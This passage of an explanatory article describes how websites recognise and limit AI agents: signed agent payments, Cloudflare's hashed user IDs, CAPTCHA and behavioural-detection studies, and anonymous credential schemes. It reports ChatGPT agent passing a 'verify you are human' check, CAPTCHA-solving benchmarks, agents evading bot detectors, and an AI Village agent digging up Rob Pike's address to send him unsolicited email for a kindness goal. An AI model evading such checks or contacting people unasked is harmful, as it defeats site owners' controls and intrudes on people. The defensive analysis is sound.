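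Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, also uses Web Bot Auth signatures. In its guide, Mastercard asks merchants to check an ID token for the customer and a signed container for the payment details, and to test that recognised customers who shop through an agent still get their loyalty benefits and personal prices. Cloudflare describes a separate checking procedure for each card network, so a shop that wants to recognise both kinds of agent needs a verifier that supports both procedures.

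It is unclear how many purchases people have made with either system. Visa's introductory page offers merchants a rulebook and sample code but gives no usage figures.

### How Cloudflare makes a hashed user ID

Visa's protocol is for shopping, and it relies on the agent to describe its customer. On 5 November 2026, in Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)*, Becker proposed a broader approach to agents that run on their operators' servers. Becker lists 14 problems that such agents cause and argues that nearly all of them fall on websites. They include disputed purchases and agents reading articles for people who never visit the site or see its advertisements.

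The post also describes tools that were available to Cloudflare's customers that week. One of them, the hashed user ID, lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. It appears to be the identifier of the same name that Cloudflare introduced in March 2026 to fight account fraud.

Suppose kettles.example uses Cloudflare, and Ana's agent logs in to her account there as ana@mail.example. The login form passes through Cloudflare on its way to the shop. Cloudflare reads the username and hashes it to get an identifier, say 5d81c0. Cloudflare says it doesn't log or store the username itself. It finds common login pages automatically, and a site with an unusual login page can use a Cloudflare setting to specify which part of the form holds the username.

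The same username always produces the same identifier on that site, so Ana's should be 5d81c0 whether she logs in on her phone or sends an agent. The agent's operator doesn't have to cooperate or even know about it.

According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, a site owner can use the identifier to see which accounts are most active and what devices and locations they use, or to find accounts that attackers are targeting with leaked passwords. The owner can also write a rule to challenge or block one account. *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard that Cloudflare added in October for these investigations.

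A ticket shop can already suspend a reseller's account in its own database. With the identifier, it can block the reseller's requests at Cloudflare, before they reach the shop's servers. It can also see the account's activity alongside Cloudflare's evidence about the traffic, which may help it find the reseller.

Some of that evidence is harder to interpret when customers use agents. In March, Cloudflare gave the example of an account accessed from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes, which used to be a good sign of a stolen password. Now Ana could be at home in London while her agent logs in from a data centre in California, and a shop that blocked the account would lose a genuine customer.

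The identifier also depends on a login. An agent that reads a public web page without logging in has no username to hash, so the identifier doesn't help a publisher when agents read its articles and no person sees the ads. The site must also turn the feature on, and according to Cloudflare's documentation, it is available only to Enterprise customers with its Bot Management service.

### Whether the identifier follows a user between sites

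Cloudflare makes a different identifier for each site. Ana might be 5d81c0 at kettles.example and e27b49 at shoes.example, even if she uses the same email address at both. The two shops couldn't use these identifiers to discover that they share a customer, but they could still compare the email addresses they already have.

The shops have to trust Cloudflare with the usernames, but not the operator's hashing, because the operator does none. Cloudflare handles the usernames for both sites, so it could connect them. It says it doesn't store them, but a customer has no practical way to check. The shops already trust Cloudflare with the rest of their traffic, including the login form, so the hashed ID adds little to what Cloudflare could learn.

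By contrast, another Cloudflare service gives a user a permanent web address to assign to several agents, which then present it to merchants, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. If Ana's agents gave the same address to both shops, the shops could easily match her purchases. Ana could use a pseudonym to hide her name, but shops could still recognise the pseudonym if she used the same one everywhere.

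### When an abuser opens a new account

If the ticket shop blocks the reseller's identifier, the reseller can register with another email address. The new username produces a new identifier, and nothing in it connects the two accounts.

Cloudflare argues that an abuser can switch IP addresses almost effortlessly but has to set up each new account and make it look credible. It tries to make creating accounts harder with two checks at signup. One recognises throwaway email services. The other rates an email address as low, medium or high risk, partly by how random it looks, so john.smith@example.com is rated less risky than a8xk2m9p@example.com.

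These checks will probably stop careless abusers, but a patient one can register ordinary-looking names with an ordinary email provider. The second check may also inconvenience honest people who use random-looking addresses for privacy, although the site can give them a further challenge instead of refusing them.

The bigger weakness is that AI agents reduce the effort required. In November, Becker wrote that agents "put up with friction no person would" and can work in parallel around the clock. If that is right, it undermines Cloudflare's argument from March. A reseller who would have given up after filling in 20 registration forms can now have software fill in 2,000. The site would have to demand something an agent can't produce as easily, such as a payment card or a phone number, which would also put off some genuine customers.

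Blocking an account is also a poor remedy if the abuser has stolen it. The identifier is tied to the username, so blocking the identifier shuts out the account's owner along with the thief.

### The Trusted Agent Delegation coalition

A site could deal better with new accounts if the agent's operator told it which user had sent the agent. OpenAI, for example, could give the ticket shop an identifier for the reseller's ChatGPT account. The identifier would stay the same if the reseller registered with the shop under a new email address, so the reseller would need a new ChatGPT account to escape the block.

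Cloudflare is experimenting with a similar approach that uses the Forwarded header, a part of a web request where an intermediary can describe the party it is acting for. Proxies commonly use it to pass on a visitor's original internet address. For a cloud agent, the information about the user would have to come from the operator. A site would have to trust the operator to report it accurately, whereas a hashed user ID doesn't require that trust. To avoid giving websites a new way to track people, the operator would also have to use a different identifier for each site.

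Becker wants open standards for this kind of reporting. The post starts from what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, that a user and a site should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. Sites should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" the user as if they had visited directly. They should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable.

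The post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Having a scale makes sense because a newspaper needs to know much less about someone reading a free article than a bank does about someone moving money. If every site could demand the fullest identification, people who sent an agent to read the news would have less privacy than people who read it themselves.

Cloudflare announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members. The coalition's prospects depend a good deal on whether operators such as OpenAI and Meta have joined, because they know which user is behind each of their agents' visits and the websites don't. Websites and filtering companies could write a format for passing on that information, but the operators would still have to supply it. Operators might agree so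 that their other users aren't blocked along with an abuser. They might also worry that shops would use the information to win back direct relationships with customers who now go through an agent.

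## ChatGPT agent and the "I am not a robot" box: CAPTCHAs and behavioural detection

In July 2025 a Reddit user posted two screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent using what appeared to be a link-conversion site. When the agent reached a Cloudflare checkbox labelled "Verify you are human", it ticked the box, explaining that "this step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot", according to Futurism. It passed the check and converted the link.

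The story comes only from that one user's account, according to PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'*. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) classes the event as a hazard, because it could plausibly lead to harm but hadn't done so. The screenshots don't show why Cloudflare let the agent through. The agent's browser may have passed the same tests as a person's, or Cloudflare may have recognised OpenAI's signature, since OpenAI began signing the agent's requests that month.

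Signatures and address lists help a site identify whose software is visiting. A human-verification box is supposed to detect whether a visitor is software at all, even if it tries to hide this.

### What the box measures

Cloudflare's box, Turnstile, does most of its checking without a click. A script runs a series of small tests in the visitor's browser. One is proof of work, a puzzle that takes little computation for one page visit but a great deal for millions. Other tests check whether the browser's built-in functions behave as they should, or look for signs of human behaviour.

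Cloudflare uses the results to decide how hard to make the check. On the setting it recommends, Turnstile decides whether to show a checkbox based on how risky the visitor appears. A site can instead choose a version that never needs a click, or one that visitors can't see.

The click itself adds a little evidence, because people take a measurable time to notice a checkbox and click it, as Elmore and Wolters point out in *Introducing Precursor*. But the visitor's computer does the proof of work, so an agent can complete it at least as well as a person with a laptop can. ChatGPT agent also uses a real browser, so tests that expose a crude imitation of Chrome might not expose the agent.

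### Puzzles that machines were supposed to fail

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In *Explaining CAPTCHA*, Rijo (2026) describes its premise as economic. The website sets a task that is easy for a person but expensive to automate, which raises the cost of registering accounts or copying pages in bulk.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea behind CAPTCHAs to a 2003 paper by Luis von Ahn and three co-authors, who proposed using hard AI problems for security. Such a test works only while the problem stays hard. Designers moved from distorted text to picture recognition, and then to puzzles that require visitors to drag pieces or click on things in order. By May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a benchmark of 20 puzzle types, left out distorted text and simple picture sorting because basic image-recognition models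 could already solve them. Rijo reports that software now passes CAPTCHAs faster than people do.

AI agents still fail some CAPTCHAs. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, which commonly asks visitors to pick out pictures of objects such as traffic lights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges kept timing out. Roundtable sells a rival method of bot detection, so it benefits when CAPTCHAs look weak.

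Song and colleagues ran a broader test in June 2026, with eight models and ten kinds of puzzle on web pages they had built. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90% of the puzzles on uncluttered pages, and Qwen-Max did worst, with 9.4%. All five leading models could read distorted text almost perfectly. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even Opus managed it only 55.5% of the time. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, Opus averaged 62%.

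The researchers then made eight of the puzzles stricter by requiring the model to reach the correct answer through a plausible series of clicks and drags.

| Model | Success when only the answer counts | Success when the solving process counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.6% | 5.0% |

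These drops suggest that watching how a visitor solves a puzzle adds a good deal of protection. But the main results include no human scores, so they don't show how many people would fail the stricter version. The researchers also wrote their own rules for what counts as a plausible solution, and a commercial CAPTCHA might classify the same clicks differently.

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) compares agents with people on puzzles designed around things that people still do more easily than AI models. People passed 98.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt, while the best of six models passed 5.9%. The agents often looked at the right part of the puzzle but did the wrong thing, such as pressing "Submit" when they should have dragged something. Giving them more steps and a larger budget didn't help.

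The 90% and 5.9% pass rates are compatible because the two studies used different puzzles, and the second set was designed to defeat agents. A website owner therefore learns little from a claim that "AI can solve CAPTCHAs" without knowing which ones. These figures also date quickly. A puzzle that defeats every model in February may be easy for one released in the autumn, and the puzzles in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* would then need replacing.

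Even a very capable model can get stuck on a CAPTCHA. In September 2026, Anthropic published a security report that included a transcript of a Claude model trying to pick the odd shape out of a set. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account saying that the model went over the same images repeatedly and doubted its own conclusions until the challenge expired. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports the same episode. One transcript can't establish a failure rate, but it resembles what happened to GPT-5 in Roundtable's test. In both cases the time limit was part of the obstacle, and a faster model might have got through.

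### Telling agents from people by how they browse

Behavioural detection infers whether a visitor is automated from its technical traits and actions. It needs no puzzle, and it can continue after the visitor has entered the site. Detectors use several kinds of evidence:

- **The connection:** whether the address belongs to a home internet provider or a data centre, for example.
- **The browser:** its screen size, installed fonts, time zone and similar properties, which together make up a browser fingerprint.
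- **The pointer and keyboard:** how the visitor moves, scrolls, clicks and types.
- **The rhythm of requests:** how many pages the visitor loads, in what order and how quickly.

In July 2026 Cloudflare launched Precursor, a script that collects pointer and keyboard signals throughout a visit. In their announcement, Elmore and Wolters argue that modern bots can look legitimate in short bursts, but that imitating a person for a whole session is hard. A human hand moves in arcs, trembles slightly and overshoots its target. Precursor also compares signals, for instance by checking that typing happens only when the visitor has selected a text field. It records the timing of keystrokes but not which keys the visitor pressed. Elmore and Wolters give no error rates, so readers can't tell from the announcement how well the method works.

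Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, measured this kind of detection on a website they built, where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. They sent seven AI agents to it, including ChatGPT agent, Comet and Claude's Chrome extension, for about 1,000 sessions each, and recorded 546 sessions by 56 undergraduates on their own computers. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and used it to classify the visitor in each remaining session as one of the seven agents or a human.

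The agents' pointer movements and typing differed clearly from the students'. A student's pointer travelled across the page between clicks, whereas an agent's jumped to the next target. Students typed more slowly and much less evenly than the agents that used keystrokes. Some agents pasted their text or filled in a whole field at once.

The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which falls when the classifier misses members of a group or wrongly adds others to it. A perfect score is 1.

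| Evidence | F1 on familiar tasks | F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties only | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour only | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The near-perfect scores apply to websites the classifier had been trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, it was much less accurate using behaviour alone, because filling in a flight form produces different movements from reading a forum. Adding browser properties recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the agents ran on only a handful of computers, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise those machines, whereas a real shop would get visits from the same agents on millions of different computers.

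The classifier also needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best performance, or one minute if it could use browser properties as well. Most of the agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a shop that relied on behaviour alone might not identify an agent until just after it had bought something.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained only to separate people from conventional bots often mistake AI agents for people. They used more than 14,000 recorded human sessions, 5,000 simulated bot sessions and 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome. Three of their four detectors mistook between 30.0% and 39.1% of the agent sessions for human ones. The fourth, which used XGBoost, caught every agent. When they added "agent" as a third category, the detectors they retrained also caught every agent.

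Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a detector with only two categories can't represent agents properly, and they call XGBoost's success brittle because it depends on traces that browser-automation software happens to leave. But the detectors with three categories depend on much the same traces. They detect the software that operates the browser, not the AI's reasoning, so an agent built on different software might evade them. The human sessions also came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agent filled in forms, searched and read web pages, so some of the difference between the two groups may have come from the task.

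Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five commercial bot detectors, including Turnstile and Roundtable's own product, and found significant differences in how well they recognised modern bots and AI agents. Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots, and six of their seven agents completed the tasks anyway. Cloudflare stopped only Manus, which it lists as a verified bot and probably recognised because Manus identified itself. The researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid detection, and Precursor didn't exist yet.

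Either a person or an agent controlled each of these sessions throughout. In practice, a customer might browse for kettles and then ask an agent in the same browser to buy one. A detector would have to notice the change partway through the visit, which is harder than classifying a session with only one controller.

### How signals become a score

A detector has to combine its evidence into one number. Suppose that 1 in 100 visits to an online shop comes from an agent, so the odds that a visitor is an agent are 1 to 99. Suppose also that agents are 20 times as likely as people to connect from a data centre, and 30 times as likely to keep the pointer still between clicks. If a visitor connects from a data centre, the odds rise to 20 to 99. If the visitor's pointer also never moves between clicks, they rise to 600 to 99. The probability that the visitor is a person is then 99 in 699, or about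 14%.

This calculation assumes that the two signals are unrelated. If people who connect through data centres also tended to use the keyboard instead of a mouse, multiplying the two figures would exaggerate the evidence against them. Commercial systems usually use large amounts of past traffic to learn how to weigh signals. Cloudflare's main model, for example, estimates the probability that a client is human and converts it to the bot score from 1 to 99. Cloudflare warns customers that scores can shift as the model learns, so a rule based on them may block different visitors over time.

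The site then chooses a threshold and blocks or challenges anyone who scores below it. How many innocent people this affects depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of visitors who really are agents. Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* advertises a detector that catches 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate users. If those rates held everywhere, 100,000 visits would produce these results:

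| Share of visits by agents | Agents caught | Agents missed | People flagged | People as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 56,316 | 684 | 86 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 988 | 12 | 198 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1 | 200 | 67% |

The first row uses Cloudflare's figure for all bots' share of HTML requests. A site with that much automated traffic can be fairly confident that a flagged visitor is a machine. In the last row, the same detector is wrong about two out of three visitors it flags, because a much larger share of the traffic is human.

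The site can change the balance by moving its threshold. Suppose the middle row comes from blocking every score below 30. Blocking only scores below 10 might spare 180 of the 198 people but admit another 200 agents. Blocking everything below 50 might catch 7 of the 12 missed agents but also block 1,500 more people. A bank might accept those extra blocks for a money transfer, whereas a newspaper would probably lose more from turning away readers than from admitting a few agents.

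Many sites show flagged visitors a CAPTCHA so that people who were wrongly flagged can still get in. But if agents passed it as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed reCAPTCHA v2, about 593 of the 988 flagged agents would also get in.

### Detection and signatures together

A signature shows which operator's key signed a request, so it can identify a known operator that wants websites to recognise it. Websites have to rely on detection for everyone else, and only a small share of agent traffic is signed.

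| | Signature | Behavioural detection |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the operator's cooperation | Yes | No |
| What the site learns | A name it can check | A probability, sometimes with a guess at which agent it is |
| Typical mistake | A technical fault makes a genuine signature fail | A person looks automated, or an agent looks human |
| After an update to the agent | Still works if the operator keeps signing | May need retraining |

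Many detection companies now check signatures alongside their older methods. Wang and colleagues argue that websites still need both because signing is voluntary. Some agents in their study, including Comet, Browser Use and OpenAI's Atlas browser, didn't take part in Web Bot Auth.

It makes sense for a site to check for a signature first. If the signature is valid, the site can apply its rule for that agent without guessing. If there is none, it can fall back on a score. Checking in this order also removes a reason for honest agents to imitate people. Detection remains useful after a signature has passed, because a verified agent can still misbehave.

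Better detection could also lead more operators to sign. Agents such as Comet's Assistant can often pass for the customer, but scripts such as Precursor run inside the page and can track pointer and keyboard activity. If these scripts reliably detected unsigned agents, those agents would lose the advantage of anonymity. The results on unfamiliar tasks suggest that detectors aren't yet reliable enough for this.

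Cloudflare itself has argued that it matters less and less whether a visitor is a bot or a human, according to PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*. A shop that welcomes agents may care more about whether a visitor is hoarding stock than whether it is human. But a site that sells advertising or runs opinion surveys still needs to know whether its visitors are people.

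### What human tests cost people

Cloudflare issued 2.14 billion security checks a day in 2023 and 5.35 billion a day in 2025. Bots receive many of them, and some require no action from the visitor, so these figures don't measure how much time people lose. But if people received only one billion of those daily checks, even a 0.2% error rate would fail genuine visitors two million times a day.

Those errors won't affect everyone equally. A blind person can't get past a picture puzzle unless the site offers an alternative, and someone whose hands shake may be unable to drag a puzzle piece into place. A time limit that stops a slow AI model can also stop someone who needs longer to read the instructions.

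Behavioural detection removes the puzzle but may mistake some people for agents, a problem that is less visible. Someone who navigates with a keyboard may produce no pointer movement, and dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. Both resemble traits that identified the agents in Wang and colleagues' study. The researchers acknowledge that their 56 undergraduates don't represent the full range of human behaviour, and an error rate measured on such a group could greatly understate the rate for people who use assistive technology.

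Cloudflare says Turnstile meets level AA of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2, the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. That is good evidence that people with disabilities can operate the box, but it doesn't show how often the hidden tests misjudge them. Some may also want an AI agent to handle websites they find difficult, and a site that blocks the agent blocks them too.

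People who protect their privacy face similar trouble. A VPN gives them an address shared with strangers, some of whom may run bots. A browser that hides its fonts or screen size removes evidence that could have helped its user pass, and one that blocks scripts can't run Turnstile's tests. Deleting cookies can also erase the record that a visitor has already passed.

Mozilla's *Firefox’s CAPTCHA Detection* explains that Firefox counts CAPTCHAs separately in normal and private browsing, and that anyone quoting the figures needs to know which mode and privacy settings they cover. Separate counts could show how many more CAPTCHAs people face when they browse privately. Anonymous tokens might spare people some of these tests by letting them prove that another site vouches for them without giving their name.

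## Private Access Control Tokens and Anonymous Bot Authentication: admission without a name

Two recent proposals would let websites admit visitors much as a cinema usher does. The usher learns from a ticket that its holder has paid, but not who the holder is, and then tears the ticket so that nobody can use it again. Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) are mainly for people and the agents in their browsers, who would face fewer CAPTCHAs. Anonymous Bot Authentication is for crawlers and other bots whose operators would rather not sign every request in their own name.

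### Who vouches for a visitor under PACT

Dennis Jackson of Mozilla proposed PACT in early December 2025, according to a digest from the web standards consortium W3C (2025). At a workshop in London the following May, participants agreed that their main aim was to let someone who had passed a check on one site reuse the result on others. Schlesinger (2026), who works at Google, reports that they thought this should also cover AI agents in browsers.

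Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June 2026 with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify. Sites that have good reason to believe a visitor is a person would issue that visitor anonymous tokens. The visitor's browser would then present the tokens to other sites to prove "that a human is in the loop".

The detailed design that grew out of the workshop is called MoLE. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) divides the work between anchors, which vouch for visitors, and moderators, which decide whom to admit. A moderator can be the website itself or a company that filters its traffic, and it chooses which anchors to trust.

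Suppose Ana has an account with a bookshop that acts as an anchor. When she logs in, the bookshop gives her browser an endorsement. Later she visits kettles.example for the first time, through a VPN. The kettle shop knows nothing about her and might normally show her a CAPTCHA. Instead, her browser proves it holds an endorsement from one of the anchors the shop accepts. In exchange, the shop gives her browser a credential that she can use again there but nowhere else.

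| | What it learns about Ana | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bookshop (anchor) | Who she is on its own site, and that it endorsed her | Where she uses the endorsement |
| Kettle shop (moderator) | That an anchor on its list endorsed her, and whether her credential meets its conditions | Her name, which anchor endorsed her, and which earlier visits were hers |

The design is supposed to keep these secrets even if the two shops compare records. But if the kettle shop accepts only one anchor, it knows which one endorsed her.

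An anchor can endorse someone for logging in, making a payment or solving a CAPTCHA. An endorsement for solving a CAPTCHA would be poor evidence that someone is human, since AI agents can solve many CAPTCHAs.

Ana's browser agent could also present her credential. The kettle shop couldn't tell from the credential whether Ana or the agent was shopping, and if the agent misbehaved, Ana would lose access. This would suit an agent like Comet's Assistant, but not a shop like Amazon, which wants to know which visitors are agents. Schlesinger and colleagues also allow a separate set of anchors for agents, which would let sites treat them differently.

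### How a bot gets a credential

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply the same machinery to bots. They worry that sites could use Web Bot Auth to discriminate against particular bots, such as the consumer organisation's price-checking bot in Daniel Gillmor's example. Under Rescorla and Barnes's scheme, that bot would get into a shop as follows:

1. The organisation registers the bot with an anchor. The anchor checks that the organisation meets its published policy, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a $100 fee.
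2. The anchor signs an endorsement, which the bot can use at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to the shop, the bot sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the bot holds a valid endorsement from this anchor.
4. The shop, acting as its own moderator, gives the bot a credential with a usage limit.
5. The bot spends part of that limit on each request.

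The shop has to stop the bot from using its endorsement repeatedly to collect new credentials. The bot's proof therefore includes a number called a nullifier, which its software calculates from a secret in the endorsement, the shop's domain and the current period, such as a day. If the bot tries again at the same shop that day, it produces the same number and the shop refuses. At another shop or on another day the number is different, and nobody can tell that the two numbers came from the same bot.

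Rescorla and Barnes noticed that MoLE's version of the nullifier seems to leave out the shop's domain. If so, a bot that used its endorsement at two shops on one day would give both the same number, and the shops could match their records.

The bot could send a zero-knowledge proof of its endorsement with every request instead of using the credential, but such proofs take much more computation and bandwidth.

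### A limit of 100 pages a day

Suppose the shop wants each bot to load at most 100 pages a day. It can use a scheme called Anonymous Credit Tokens, in which a credential contains a balance and a random serial number. The bot's first credential has a balance of 100 and a serial number that the shop hasn't seen.

To load a page, the bot reveals its credential's serial number, say 7f3a, and proves that the balance is at least 1. The shop checks that nobody has used 7f3a before, records it, and sends the page with a replacement credential, which has a balance of 99 and a new serial number. The cryptography lets the shop subtract 1 without seeing the balance, and the shop doesn't see the new serial number until the bot loads another page.

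After 100 pages the balance is 0, so the bot can't prove that its balance is at least 1. It can't reuse an old credential, because the shop has recorded that credential's serial number. It also can't get a new credential until tomorrow, because a second request today would have the same nullifier.

If 50 bots each load 100 pages, the shop ends the day with 5,000 serial numbers and no way to sort them by bot. This works only if each bot's balance stays hidden. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that a site could use a visible counter to track visitors. If one request shows 87 credits left and the next shows 86, both probably came from the same bot.

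The bot must wait for each replacement before making another request, so it can't load ten pages at once with one credential. A related scheme, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, allows simultaneous requests, but a site can't revoke those credentials once the client has them.

In Cloudflare's tests, checking and replacing a credential took about 1.8 milliseconds of server time. At that rate, a site with 10,000 such requests a second would need about 18 processor cores for this task alone.

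The limit applies to each endorsement, so a bot with three endorsements could load 300 pages. Anchors therefore have to ration endorsements. Bots can also pool their allowances. If one bot needs only the kettle shop and another only a shoe shop, they can share their endorsements and each load 200 pages at the shop it needs.

### Cutting off one abuser

If a bot starts trying stolen passwords on the shop's login page, the shop can refuse to replace the bot's credential, as *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) explains. The bot then has no credential left to present. The shop doesn't find out who runs the bot, and other bots with endorsements from the same anchor can keep using the site.

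The shop has very little evidence for this decision. Cloudflare notes that an attack may become clear only over many requests, and the shop can't tell which requests came from the same bot. The shop can instead deduct extra credits for each suspicious request, so that an attacker runs out sooner. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity makes password attacks harder to detect, though the shop can still use other evidence, such as internet addresses.

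The block is also temporary. The next day the bot can use its endorsement to get a new credential, and the shop won't know it's the same bot. The shop can't tell the anchor which bot to expel. It could stop accepting the anchor, but that would shut out all of the anchor's other bots.

Credentials could still help with the ticket reseller who uses ChatGPT's shared browser. Cloudflare suggests that an AI company could give each logged-in user a limited number of anonymous tokens. A ticket shop could then limit the reseller without blocking everyone else who uses the browser. A hashed user ID would let the shop block the reseller for longer, but only if the reseller logs in.

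| | Web Bot Auth | PACT, in the MoLE design | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The site can keep a record of an operator's conduct | A user can lose access if their agent misbehaves | The anchor vets operators, but the site can't audit a particular bot |
| Privacy | The site can link all visits by an operator's agents | The credential reveals neither the client nor its anchor | The site may learn the anchor, but not which of its clients is visiting |
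| Blocking a single abuser | The site can block an operator, along with all its users | The site can cut off one credential without knowing whose it is | The site can cut off one bot until the next period |
| Dependence on issuers | None for the signature, though filtering companies keep lists of trusted operators | The client needs an endorsement from an anchor the site accepts | The bot needs an endorsement from an anchor the site accepts |

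A site that only wants to keep bots from overloading its servers doesn't need to know who runs them. A publisher that wants to charge a particular AI company, or complain to it, needs Web Bot Auth or something like it. A site could use both anonymous and named authentication. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare helped write the Web Bot Auth draft and MoLE.

Under either anonymous scheme, a site still sees the visitor's internet address and can take a browser fingerprint. If a browser gets a credential and uses it a second later, the site can also guess from the timing that both requests came from the same person. CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026) therefore says Cloudflare's technology chief overstated the case in claiming that PACT involves no sacrifice of privacy. This criticism is fair, although the methods PACT is meant to replace usually reveal more.

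### Who gets to be an anchor

CBINEWS also objects that nobody has defined how well a site must know its visitors before it can vouch for them. Depending on the rules, people with unusual browsers or habits might find tokens harder to get. According to CBINEWS, earlier technical discussions indicate that Google and Mozilla developers don't intend to exclude particular devices or browsers.

Schlesinger and colleagues address the worry about concentrated power by letting each moderator choose its anchors. In Privacy Pass, an older system of anonymous tokens, websites that want to accept the same tokens have to agree on an issuer, which favours a few large ones. MoLE doesn't require that agreement. Its usage limits also make it less risky for a site to try an unfamiliar anchor, because they restrict the damage each bad endorsement can do.

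They concede that large moderators still have an advantage. A company that guards many sites sees more of what visitors do and can apply one limit across all those sites. Cloudflare would presumably benefit.

Rescorla and Barnes compare anchors to the certificate authorities that vouch for websites' encryption keys, a relatively small group that millions of sites rely on. They want a bot to be able to get into most sites with a few credentials, and they regard constant demands for endorsements from new anchors as the worst outcome. Relying on a few anchors is convenient for bots, but it gives the most widely accepted anchors a good deal of power. A bot that those anchors rejected would have trouble getting into almost any site, even one that had no objection to it.

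A popular anchor would also be an attractive target. Anyone who stole its private key could make unlimited endorsements, and every site that trusted the anchor would accept them until it learned of the theft.

### Visitors without a token

Some legitimate visitors may have no anchor willing to endorse them, such as a person who avoids online accounts for privacy or a student running a small research crawler. If most visitors had tokens, sites could start treating everyone else as suspicious.

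*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) proposes that when a site requests a credential but doesn't require one, browsers should sometimes decline at random, even if they have one. Sites would then regularly see ordinary customers without credentials and would have a reason to keep serving them properly.

This might work for a shop that would lose sales by turning those customers away. But browser makers would have to accept that their users would sometimes get avoidable CAPTCHAs, which PACT is supposed to reduce. The safeguard also doesn't apply to sites that require credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that even without MoLE, websites can refuse anyone they like. Still, an easy and reliable way to recognise endorsed visitors could make it more tempting to refuse the rest.

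### What is available in December 2026

*Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (Manic, 2026) reports that PACT wasn't in use by 31 July 2026, and there is no sign that it has launched since. The MoLE drafts of July 2026 are individual proposals that no IETF working group had adopted at the time. The protocol draft still has "TODO" in many places, including most of its sections on privacy and security. The IETF has opened a mailing list to discuss MoLE.

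Anonymous Bot Authentication is also only a specification. Rescorla and Barnes published the first version in April 2026 and revised it in July. They warn that it hasn't had significant security analysis. The Web Bot Auth working group discussed it in July but adopted Meunier's draft in September.

Some of the underlying technology is further along. Privacy Pass became a standard in 2024, and Cloudflare has published demonstration code for Anonymous Credit Tokens. In the demonstration, an AI agent gets a credential for three requests and uses it to read a pizza menu.

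Earlier anonymous tokens never gained support from all the major browsers. Prosopo's *Private Access Control Tokens (PACT)* reports that only Safari adopted Private Access Tokens, and that several browser makers never supported a similar scheme, Private State Tokens. PACT has a better chance of wide adoption because the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox back it, but Apple, which makes Safari, wasn't among the partners in the June announcement.

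## An unsolicited email from an AI agent: what SPF, DKIM and DMARC establish

On Christmas Day 2025 an AI agent sent an unsolicited email to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, to thank him for his work. Pike responded furiously online. Email had standard ways to check a sender long before the web had signed requests, but none of them is designed to stop a message like this one.

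### What the AI Village agents sent

The agent belonged to AI Village, an experiment in which AI agents pursue goals set by Sage, a nonprofit. Each agent has its own computer and an account with Google Workspace, Google's email and office service for organisations. On 22 December, Sage told the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

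*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's logs. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address. It opened Gmail in a browser, typed six paragraphs of praise and clicked "Send". The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" and the address was claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org. The email ended with a notice that the reader was interacting with an AI system.

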